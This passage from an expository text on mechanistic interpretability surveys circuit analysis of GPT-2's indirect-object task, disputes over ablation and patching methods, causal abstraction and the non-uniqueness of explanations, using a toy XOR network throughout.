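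They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes.

| Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token and induction | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the name movers' attention to "John" |
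| Name mover | Copy the name they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers stop working |

Separate experiments supported many of these roles. For example, Wang and colleagues calculated what the name movers would output if they attended to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They also found that the signal about "John" mainly encodes position. Patching in a different position for the first "John" greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching in a different name at the same position had little effect. The induction heads therefore have a different role here from their better-known one, which is to continue a repeated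 sequence.

They tested the whole circuit with mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over some set of inputs. When they ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance.

The circuit also suggested a way to mislead the model. If the model finds the right name by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated "Mary", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

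The circuit explains how the heads pass information along but not what the MLPs do to it, which is a large gap. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of these together made the model unable to do the task. Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, uses it to study the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

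### Backup heads

To check that they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all the ones they knew about. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had started copying the name, which researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues suggest that it comes from dropout, but they did not test this. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which favours networks that can work without them.

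Self-repair makes ablation results harder to interpret. As with the microprocessor's transistors, a component may matter even if removing it has little effect.

Self-repair also means that a circuit can reproduce the behaviour and still be incomplete. Suppose a network contains two copies of the same circuit and gives the right answer if either copy works. One copy alone would pass the test of sufficiency. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, which they call completeness. They removed the same set of heads, K, from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compared what was left:

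incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. If the circuit includes everything relevant, this number should be small for every choice of K. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found a value of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's normal score of 3.56. They could not make sense of most of these sets, which mixed heads from several classes.

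An explanation of how the model normally picks "Mary" can leave out the backup heads, but an explanation of what happens when part of the model fails has to include them. The circuit's poor completeness result matters more, because it shows that the circuit leaves out something about how the heads depend on each other, and the researchers could not identify what.

### What an ablation asks

The figure of 87 per cent also depends on how the experimenter ablates. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used exactly the same method. They repeated the test on the indirect-object circuit with small variations. The score fell when they replaced activations with values from another sentence instead of averages, and rose when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. The variation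 that best matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed ablates connections at the specific word positions in the circuit. Its median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

The toy network shows why the ablation method can matter so much. For the inputs (0,1) and (1,0), h1 and the output are both 1. Setting h1 to 0 changes the output to 0, so h1 seems essential. Replacing h1 with its average over the two inputs changes nothing, so h1 seems irrelevant. Both results are correct. Setting h1 to 0 tests why the output is 1 rather than 0. Averaging h1 tests what makes the output differ between the two inputs, and in this case the output is the same for both.

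Miller and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the indirect-object task. Zero ablation would suit someone who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation preserves that information and tests only how the model picks the right name. They also studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where automatic circuit-finding methods had appeared to miss some correct connections. The methods recovered every correct connection when the researchers defined the "correct" circuit using the same kind of ablation that the methods used.

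So the choice of ablation is part of what is being explained, and a score reported without it is incomplete. This doesn't undermine circuit analysis. Their more worrying finding is that even with a fixed method, the scores varied enormously between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit that matches the model on average may match it badly on many individual sentences, and an explanation of how the model handles a sentence should hold for that sentence.

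### Patching a direction that the network does not use

Researchers often patch a direction instead of a whole component, because networks may spread a feature across many units. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that this can produce an illusion, because the direction may combine a part that carries information but has no effect on the output with a part that affects the output but normally carries no information.

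This can happen in the toy network. The inputs (0,0) and (1,0) give outputs of 0 and 1, and the difference comes entirely from h1. Patching h1 from (1,0) into the run on (0,0) changes y to 1, while patching h2 or h3 leaves y at 0. The direction with weights of −1/√2 on h2 and 1/√2 on h3 has a value of 0 on (0,0) and 1/√2 on (1,0). To patch it, we move the hidden layer along this direction until its value is 1/√2, which subtracts ½ from h2 and adds ½ to h3. The output becomes 0 − 2·(−½) = 1, so the direction appears to carry the signal.

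Testing more inputs doesn't help, because on all four inputs h3 − h2 equals g1, a hidden unit in the rival XOR network, and h1 − h2 − h3 equals the other hidden unit, g2. Patching the corresponding directions between any two inputs changes the toy network's output exactly as patching g1 or g2 would change the rival's. An experimenter who relied on this method could conclude that the toy network uses the rival's algorithm.

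Two checks would reveal the mistake. The first would show that the patch gives h2 a value of −½, which a ReLU cannot produce. The second would hold h3 at 0. The two directions then cannot distinguish (0,1) from (1,0), but the network still gets every answer right, so its answers don't depend on the distinction that the rival's algorithm uses.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues in 2024, arguing that some good explanations would count as illusions under the proposed definition, and that the reported cases came from how the directions were trained and tested. They have a point, since a feature spread across several units can only be patched by changing those units together. But successfully patching along a direction is weaker evidence than successfully patching a whole component, and it needs checks like these.

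### Training networks to have small circuits

An attention head is a large part, with nearly 200,000 weights in GPT-2 small. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to explain behaviour in terms of much smaller parts. They trained new networks at OpenAI to be less tangled from the start, rather than untangling an existing one.

After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many units.

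The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm looked for the smallest set of nodes (single units or channels) that could still perform the task with all other nodes held at their average values. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted text equally well.

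The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first layer, one unit detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes these connections as sufficient and necessary, because the circuit still works when the rest of the model is ablated and the model fails when the circuit is ablated.

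Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Because the circuit uses an average rather than a count, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake on inputs that were not used to find the circuit is better evidence for the explanation than an ablation score.

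Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Even the components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine, so those components may do other things as well. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best systems.

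The researchers have also tried to apply the method to dense models, by training a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a dense one. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. This result is promising, but they tested the approach on only two tasks. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that researchers could interpret a substantial fraction of the sparse models' remaining weights one at a time, which was not true of dense models.

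### Causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits don't meet the strictest standard for such explanations, causal scrubbing. Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed this method in 2022. It has two requirements:

- If an explanation treats two activations as meaning the same thing, swapping them should not affect performance.
- If it treats a component as irrelevant, replacing the component's activation with one from any other input should not affect performance.

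If h1 in the toy network only signaled that at least one input is on, its values 1 and 2 would be interchangeable. But copying h1 = 2 from the run on (1,1) into the run on (1,0) changes y from 1 to 2, so this interpretation fails. The claim that h3 is irrelevant holds, because no value of h3 affects the output.

The sparse circuits meet the first requirement only for some tasks, partly because the strength of a signal can matter as well as its presence. Gao and colleagues found the second requirement much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test. They defend mean ablation by arguing that its unnatural average values should usually make a circuit look worse than it is. They also found that patching between pairs of similar prompts gave good scores too easily. In one task, both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so patching could not reveal the part of the circuit that copies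 the name.

This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the circuits are small and account for most of the behaviour being studied, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the labels capture everything that matters about each activation.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, finds circuits in existing models by replacing the parts that are hard to interpret. It trains a "cross-layer transcoder" to imitate a model's MLPs. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLPs' outputs instead of reconstructing its own input. Substituting it for the MLPs gives a "replacement model", whose features are easier to label than the original neurons.

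The researchers then draw an attribution graph for a given prompt. The software *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of each active feature and each input word on every later feature and on the output. The graph also has error nodes, which represent the difference between the MLPs' actual outputs and the transcoder's predictions. Adding these differences back makes the graph consistent with the original model's output on that prompt. But an error node has no label or internal structure, so any influence that passes through it is unexplained.

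Gao and colleagues note that the graphs also don't fully explain why attention heads attend to one word and not another. They add that connections between features are noisy when computed for all inputs at once, so researchers get clean circuits only for one prompt at a time. Later work at Anthropic has made some progress on attention. Several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have also replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research.

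Large errors are a visible warning, but a replacement with small errors may still work differently from the original. In the toy network, the whole hidden layer acts as the MLP. A transcoder trained on the four inputs could learn the rival's units, g1 and g2, and reproduce every output without error. The usual preference for sparse activity would favour this solution, because on (1,1) the rival's hidden units are both 0, while h1 and h2 have a total activity of 3. The graph would then have no error node but would describe the wrong mechanism.

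Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) make a general version of this criticism in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, arguing that simplified substitutes for a model introduce outside abstractions that people can mistake for the model's own concepts. Researchers can answer part of the criticism by changing a feature and checking whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. This tests whether the feature's effects on later parts of the model are real, but not whether the MLP produced those effects the way the transcoder did.

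### Looking for mechanisms in the weights

In the 2025 essay *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that the trouble starts with analysing activations, because activations reflect the structure of the data as well as that of the network. A method that looks for patterns in activations may therefore find some that play no part in the network's computation.

The toy network's autoencoder had this problem because it separated "only x1" from "only x2", a difference that depends on h3 and does not affect the output.

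Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms in the weights instead. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced one such method in 2025. It splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Training favours simple components and solutions in which as few of them as possible are needed for any one input.

For example, we could split the toy network into three components, each containing the incoming weights, bias and output weight of one hidden unit. On (0,0), removing any one component leaves the output unchanged. On (0,1) and (1,0), the output changes only if we remove the component for h1, which counts the inputs. On (1,1), the output changes if we remove either the component for h1 or the one for h2, which corrects the count. Removing the component for h3 never changes the output. This decomposition separates what the network does with its inputs from what someone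 could read from its activations.

Decomposing the weights is easy here because each mechanism has its own unit. In a large network, a mechanism could involve many weights in several layers, and the same weight could belong to several mechanisms. The argument against relying on activations alone is good, but it doesn't show that a large network's weights will split into parts that people can understand. Even after the decomposition, the researcher still has to work out what each component does.

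### The same outputs or the same steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi have useful terms for the mistake of describing a mechanism that would produce the network's outputs but isn't the one the network uses. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer, on a given set of inputs.

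The descriptions "count the inputs and correct the count" and "check for a difference in each direction" are both behaviourally faithful to the toy network on its four inputs, but only the first is explanatorily faithful. For (1,1), the first predicts a count of 2 and a correction of 1, which are the values of h1 and h2. The second predicts that both hidden values are 0.

The definition needs a rule about what counts as a match. If we may compare the explanation with any weighted combination of hidden units, the second explanation also matches, using the combinations h3 − h2 and h1 − h2 − h3. Requiring a match with individual units would avoid this but would also rule out features that a network really spreads over several units.

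The 87 per cent score for the indirect-object circuit measures only behavioural faithfulness. The evidence for explanatory faithfulness comes from experiments on individual heads, such as those that separated position from name. This evidence is less tidy than a single score, but it bears more directly on how the model does the task.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use four conditions to define mechanistic interpretability:

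- Its explanations are model-level, so they concern the network itself and not a larger system that adds tools or repeated attempts.
- They are ontic, meaning that they refer to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions.
- They are causal-mechanistic, so they follow the process from input to output without unexplained gaps.
- They are falsifiable, so an experiment could show them to be wrong.

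The indirect-object circuit is clearly model-level and falsifiable, and it did badly on one of its own tests. However, it leaves out the MLPs. Attribution graphs leave some of the computation unexplained at their error nodes, and whether they are ontic depends on whether the transcoder's features correspond to anything in the original model. A strict reading of the definition would exclude most of the field's best-known results, so the definition works better as a description of what researchers are aiming for.

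### From single circuits to whole networks

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) criticise what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy in explainable AI, which supplies a different method for each situation. One method might show which parts of an input affected a decision, and another might show what change would have reversed it. They think such methods are useful but argue that researchers should aim for more, because no number of these methods will reveal how the system works as a whole.

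One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a "phone" label on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image would not explain why the model relies on it. Researchers looked inside the model and found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict in other images.

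Kästner and Crook conclude that researchers should study AI systems as biologists study organisms. Researchers would look for patterns, divide the system into functions, locate the parts that perform each function, and test the result by experiment, with each step informing the others. This would take more time and labour, but Kästner and Crook expect it to give better predictions and more precise control, which matter for safety when nobody can test every input.

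The CLIP example is better evidence for looking inside a model than for trying to explain the whole model, since one discovery about a group of units was enough. A circuit for one type of sentence is also not much broader in scope than the methods Kästner and Crook criticise. Their case for coordination is stronger, because Wang and colleagues could recognise induction heads in their circuit only after earlier researchers had described them in other settings. They also needed those descriptions for comparison to see that the heads had a different function in their circuit.

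## High-level causal models and the question of uniqueness

A list of 26 attention heads is more detail than most people want. A summary such as "The model finds the repeated name and outputs the other one" is easier to use, but it explains the network only if the network goes through those steps. Causal abstraction is a formal way to test whether it does. The test works well for rejecting a bad account, but several different accounts can pass it.

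### Matching an algorithm to a network

In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues grant that, in a sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a neural network. They ask when a simple algorithm faithfully simplifies those facts.

They describe the network and the algorithm as two causal models, each consisting of variables and rules by which some variables determine others. The low-level model has a variable for every unit, while the high-level model has only a few, such as "the number of active inputs". An alignment between the two models assigns each high-level variable its own group of units and translates the values of those units into a value of the variable. It may leave some units out.

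To test an alignment, we can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. Or we can translate the intervention first, carry it out on the algorithm, and run the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if both routes always lead to the same place. With L for the network, H for the algorithm, i for the intervention and τ for the translation:

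τ(L after i) = H after τ(i)

This has to hold for every intervention that has a translation, so it is much stricter than requiring only the same outputs. It is close to Kaplan's mapping requirement, but it allows one variable to correspond to many units.

For example, Geiger and colleagues simplify a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. Its hidden units are ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1) and ReLU(x1 + x2), and its output is half their sum. They first remove the third unit and let the output depend directly on x1 and x2 instead. Then they merge the other two units into one variable that records only which input is larger. The resulting algorithm determines which input is larger and outputs it.

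Researchers cannot try every intervention on a large network, so they rely on interchange interventions. In each test, the researcher patches activations from a "source" input into the network's run on a "base" input, makes the corresponding replacement in the algorithm, and compares the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which the outputs agree. If the base and the source are the same input, the test only checks whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

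### Two accounts of the toy network

Two models can describe how the toy network computes XOR. In model A, the network computes OR ("at least one input is on") and AND ("both are on"), then answers "OR and not AND". In model B, it counts the active inputs, then subtracts 2 if both are on. Both models align AND with h2. Model B aligns the count with h1, while model A aligns OR with h1, where 0 means false and both 1 and 2 mean true.

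Both models are right about all four inputs. Interchange interventions can also produce pairs of values that no single input does:

| h1 | h2 | Network's output y | Model B | Model A | Is y above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The third row shows the patch from the causal scrubbing example, which copies h1 from (1,1) into the run on (1,0). Only model B predicts its result. There are 16 ways to choose a base and a source. Model A is right in 10 of them when we patch h1 and in 10 when we patch h2, while model B is right in all 16 for both patches.

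Now suppose we only care about a yes-or-no answer, and the network answers "yes" when y is above 0.5. Outputs of 1 and 2 then count as "yes", and −2, −1 and 0 count as "no", so Model A passes every interchange test. Whether A is a correct account therefore depends on whether we are explaining y or the yes-or-no answer.

The two models don't contradict each other about the answer. Merging the counts 1 and 2 in B gives A. Geiger and colleagues make a similar point with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at scarlet. Likewise, "h1 was 2" is a needlessly specific explanation of why the network answered "yes" in the patched run.

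### Searching for variables across units

Both models give each variable its own unit, but many networks spread a variable over several units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes AND. With rounded weights, it is:

- h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
- h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2
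- output = h1 + h2 − 1.8, where a positive number means "yes"

This network answers all four inputs correctly. If h1 stands for x1 and h2 for x2, patching h1 from (1,1) into the run on (0,1) should change the answer to "yes". But the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer is still "no".

The weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. The hidden layer contains both inputs exactly, but rotated by that angle. Every test succeeds if we rotate the layer back, patch the first coordinate and then undo the rotation, so the guess failed only because it used the wrong coordinates.

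Distributed alignment search automates the choice of coordinates. The researcher proposes an algorithm, and the method uses gradient descent to search for a rotation of the layer under which interchange interventions have the effects the algorithm predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that the method sets aside some coordinates for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. In the original version, researchers had to find by trial and error how many dimensions each variable needed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this number too.

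Geiger and colleagues applied the search to a network that receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and must decide whether "w = x" and "y = z" have the same truth value. They found a rotation with 100 per cent accuracy for an algorithm that works out the two equalities first and then compares them.

They also got a perfect score on a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. The algorithm here had one variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the coordinates for this variable consisted of separate representations of the two words, so the network was storing the words and had not yet computed the relation between them. The equality network's variables couldn't be split in this way. A perfect score therefore doesn't show whether a network has computed a relation or has only stored the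 inputs needed to compute it later.

In the toy network, the search could return a perfect score for the wrong algorithm. The two directions that imitate the rival's units, h3 − h2 and h1 − h2 − h3, are at right angles. The direction at right angles to both, 2·h1 + h2 + h3, does not affect y. Scaled to length 1, the three form a set of coordinates that the search could learn, with the last set aside as irrelevant. "Check for a difference in each direction" would then score 100 per cent, as model B does. The earlier check of holding h3 at 0 is needed to tell them apart.

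### Counting the explanations that fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) set out to count how many explanations pass the field's tests. They trained a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR.

They first looked for circuits by testing every sub-network with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate. In the toy network, for example, unit h1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so there are two places to draw a line between "off" and "on". A line between 0 and 1 makes h1 an OR gate, and a line between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. The second reading fails because h1 and h2 would both be AND gates, and XOR can't be computed from those. In the trained network, far more readings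 survived, with an average of about 536 per circuit and a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network. They tested just two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of aligning them with the network's units that passed every interchange test, including at least one for each algorithm.

In a larger experiment, Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two units to five. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on more gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. The last few layers of a bigger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

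These totals overstate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if they differ only by one connection that does nothing. By that standard the toy network also has several circuits for XOR, some with h3 and some without, but they all fit the same account of how it computes XOR. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, when a network may do the same job twice. They read every unit as either on or off, so model B, whose count has three values, could not have been among their candidates.

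If even two different algorithms pass every interchange test on the same network, passing those tests doesn't show which one the network uses. Méloux and colleagues studied only small networks, and larger ones may behave differently. But they reasonably reply that anyone who thinks the problem goes away at scale should explain why.

### When the map does the work

Distributed alignment search usually restricts the alignment map to rotations. Causal abstraction doesn't require this, and a network might store a variable in a more complicated way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

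The toy network gives an idea of the answer. Take these three coordinates for its hidden layer:

- u = h3
- v = h1 − h3
- w = h2 − h3·(h1 − h3)

On all four inputs, u equals x1, v equals x2 and w is 0. The map is reversible, since h3 = u, h1 = u + v and h2 = w + u·v. If we patch u from the run on (1,0) into the run on (0,1), u and v are both 1. This gives h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and h3 = 1, and the output is 0, which is correct for two active inputs. Every other interchange test on u and v also succeeds. The hidden layer seems to keep the two inputs separate and leave the comparison to the output.

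This is wrong, because h2 already encodes whether both inputs are on. The account seems to work because the map includes the product u·v. Whenever the experimenter changes u, the map recalculates h2 to match, so the map performs the computation that the account attributes to the output.

Sutter and colleagues prove that for almost any network and any algorithm for the same task, there is a reversible map with which the algorithm passes every interchange test. The proof assumes that there are at most countably many possible inputs, that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input, and that each layer's activations could produce any of the possible outputs. The network also has to solve the task and have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Unless the map is restricted, then, passing the tests gives almost no information about how the network works.

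A map that exists might still be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. On the task with two equalities, linear maps matched the network's third layer much less well than its earlier layers, which suggests that the equalities are easier to find in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared and the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map scored more than 80 per cent.

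They then studied the indirect-object task in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names appear in the order "A and B … A" or "A and B … B". Of the models they describe, only the two largest had learned the task. But with a non-linear map, randomly initialised models of every size scored 100 per cent. A randomly initialised model has no method for choosing the right name, so this score can't be evidence that a model has such a method.

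Two of their results are more encouraging. When they tested a map on names it had not seen in training, the score was low, so at least some of these maps had memorised their examples. The scores of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model got better at the task, and came close to perfect only at the end. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even they can learn part of the task themselves.

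An interchange intervention tests the network and the map together, so a powerful enough map can pass even when the network contributes little. Powerful probes pose a similar problem. Testing on genuinely new inputs and comparing the results with those from random networks help in both cases.

### Does a rock compute?

Philosophers have argued about an extreme version of this problem for decades. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam claimed that any ordinary object implements every finite-state machine without inputs. For example, one such machine might alternate between two states, A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its atoms move and its surroundings affect it. If we call its states during the first, third and fifth minutes "A" and its states during the second, fourth and sixth "B", the rock goes through the machine's states in the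 right order. A similar labelling works for any machine of this kind, so it seems to follow that a rock implements all of them, and that saying an object implements one tells us almost nothing about the object.

The usual reply is that Putnam's translation covers only what happened to the rock. A machine implements a computation only if it would also have moved to the next state the program specifies had it been in a different state. David Chalmers developed this reply in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), but also showed that it isn't enough. If we add a clock and a dial to the rock, a contrived translation can get the hypothetical cases right as well. Adding a record of past inputs extends the trick to machines that take input.

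Chalmers therefore also required that the several components of a serious computation's state each correspond to a separate part of the physical system, with the right causal relations between the parts. Other philosophers object to the translation itself, because nothing unites the rock's states in the first, third and fifth minutes except that someone chose to list them together.

The result of Sutter and colleagues is closely related. Interchange interventions test hypothetical cases, as the first reply requires. A layer that preserves all the information about its input plays the same part as Chalmers's record of past inputs, and a complicated map can then match the layer's states to those of the high-level model. Chalmers's structural requirement corresponds to the older form of causal abstraction, in which every variable has its own units. Distributed alignment search dropped that restriction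 for a good reason, as the AND network shows, but this also removed some of the protection against trivial mappings.

The comparison is also limited, because Putnam's translation can be written down only after we know what the rock did, whereas researchers can test a map on inputs that weren't used to build it. If the map still works on those inputs, it reflects some regularity, even if it isn't the one the researcher had in mind.

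### Ways to narrow the choice

One response is to allow only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, and random networks do worse. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear search would miss or misdescribe those. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and deciding case by case otherwise. Even linear maps don't guarantee a unique answer. In the toy network, an ordinary rotation, which is a linear map, was enough to align the rival's algorithm with the network.

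Another is to prefer the shortest account. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, treat an explanation as a way of communicating what a network does:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

The first term measures complexity, and the second is large if the explanation is unfaithful. Because researchers know the network exactly, Gauderis and colleagues look for the shortest explanation that is faithful enough, instead of minimising the sum. Whoever needs the explanation sets the threshold. The explanation must also be detailed enough to reconstruct each component it covers, not just the overall output.

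This would count against the non-linear map in the toy network if we include the map in the explanation's length, because it contains a multiplication that the other accounts don't need. The choice between models A and B still depends on the threshold. If the threshold covers interventions on the exact value of y, only model B passes, because A makes mistakes. If only the yes-or-no answer matters, both pass, and which is shorter depends on the language. "OR and not AND" is shorter for someone who thinks in logic gates, while "count, then subtract" may be shorter for someone who thinks in arithmetic.

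Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, background and computing power, but propose measuring the simplicity of the network's own decomposition instead. This makes the criterion usable, but its link to what people find simple then needs separate justification. Méloux and colleagues question using simplicity to choose between explanations, asking whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. In their experiments, simplicity did not pick out a single explanation.

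Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm itself. Their method makes variants of each network by changing components that don't matter to the behaviour. If the two networks work in the same way, a variant should be about as similar to the other network as to its own original. The score is 1 if there is no difference on average and 0 if the variant is always closer to its original. They measure similarity by how well a linear formula can turn each network's activations into the other's.

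The variants matter because a linear formula can recover the rival's g1 and g2 from the toy network's hidden layer only when that layer includes h3.

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on a task where they knew the answers. They wrote six programs for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count its entries. They turned each program into 100 different transformers. Pairs of networks that ran the same program scored high, pairs that ran different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

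On the indirect-object task, similarity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier research that found different circuits in the two families. A few pairs of models from different families were unexpectedly similar, and Sun and Toneva can't yet explain why.

If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a larger one that works in the same way. But it can only show that two networks share an algorithm, and researchers still have to identify the algorithm. It also depends on knowing which components can be changed without altering the algorithm. If the circuit leaves out something important, some of the variants may work differently from the original.

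The last response is to stop expecting a single answer. Williams and colleagues call this expectation "the One True Decomposition" and think it has distorted how researchers interpret their results. Feature splitting, for example, looks like a failure only if we assume there is a correct number of features to find. They recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a complicated system often takes several models, each suited to a different purpose. They argue that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they point to causal abstraction as a framework that already allows descriptions at several levels.

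This is the right attitude to models A and B, because one explains the answer and the other explains the number. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately held the purpose fixed, so differences in purpose could not account for the disagreements they found. Pluralism also doesn't help us choose between model B and the rival's algorithm, because the two describe the same network differently. Holding h3 at 0 provides evidence against the rival's algorithm, and a pluralist who accepted both would ignore that evidence.

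We can therefore accept several accounts if they differ in detail or answer different questions. If they predict different results for some intervention, we should carry it out. If no intervention on the network would distinguish them, they probably differ only in vocabulary. The hard cases are those where a distinguishing experiment exists but nobody has thought of it, which may well be the usual situation in large networks.

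### An account borrowed from psychology

The same standards apply to much broader claims, such as the claim that language models work like a global workspace. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s as a theory of consciousness, describes the mind as many specialised processes working in parallel. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all of these processes can use it. The layers of a transformer also share information, since each one reads from a common stream of activations and adds its results to it. Any later layer can therefore use the results of an earlier one.

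So far this is only a resemblance. A transformer with random weights has the same shared stream, so the design alone can't show that training produced a workspace. Probing for a concept in many layers wouldn't show it either.

The theory becomes a causal account of the network once it predicts the effects of interventions. Suppose some set of directions is the workspace, and it holds "France". Replacing that with "China" should change all of the model's answers about the country's capital, language and currency. If only one of them changes, the content was not available to every process. The workspace is also supposed to have limited room, so adding a new item should push out an old one. Information that never enters the workspace should still affect some narrow, routine tasks, but not flexible ones.

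Each of these predictions could fail separately. For example, a model might share information widely without any limit on how much it can share, so "workspace" would be a misleading name for something real. Even if all the predictions held, they would support only a claim about how information flows in the model. Whether the model is conscious would depend on whether Baars's theory is true, which no experiment on a transformer's activations can establish.

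## The argument that large networks are too complex to reduce

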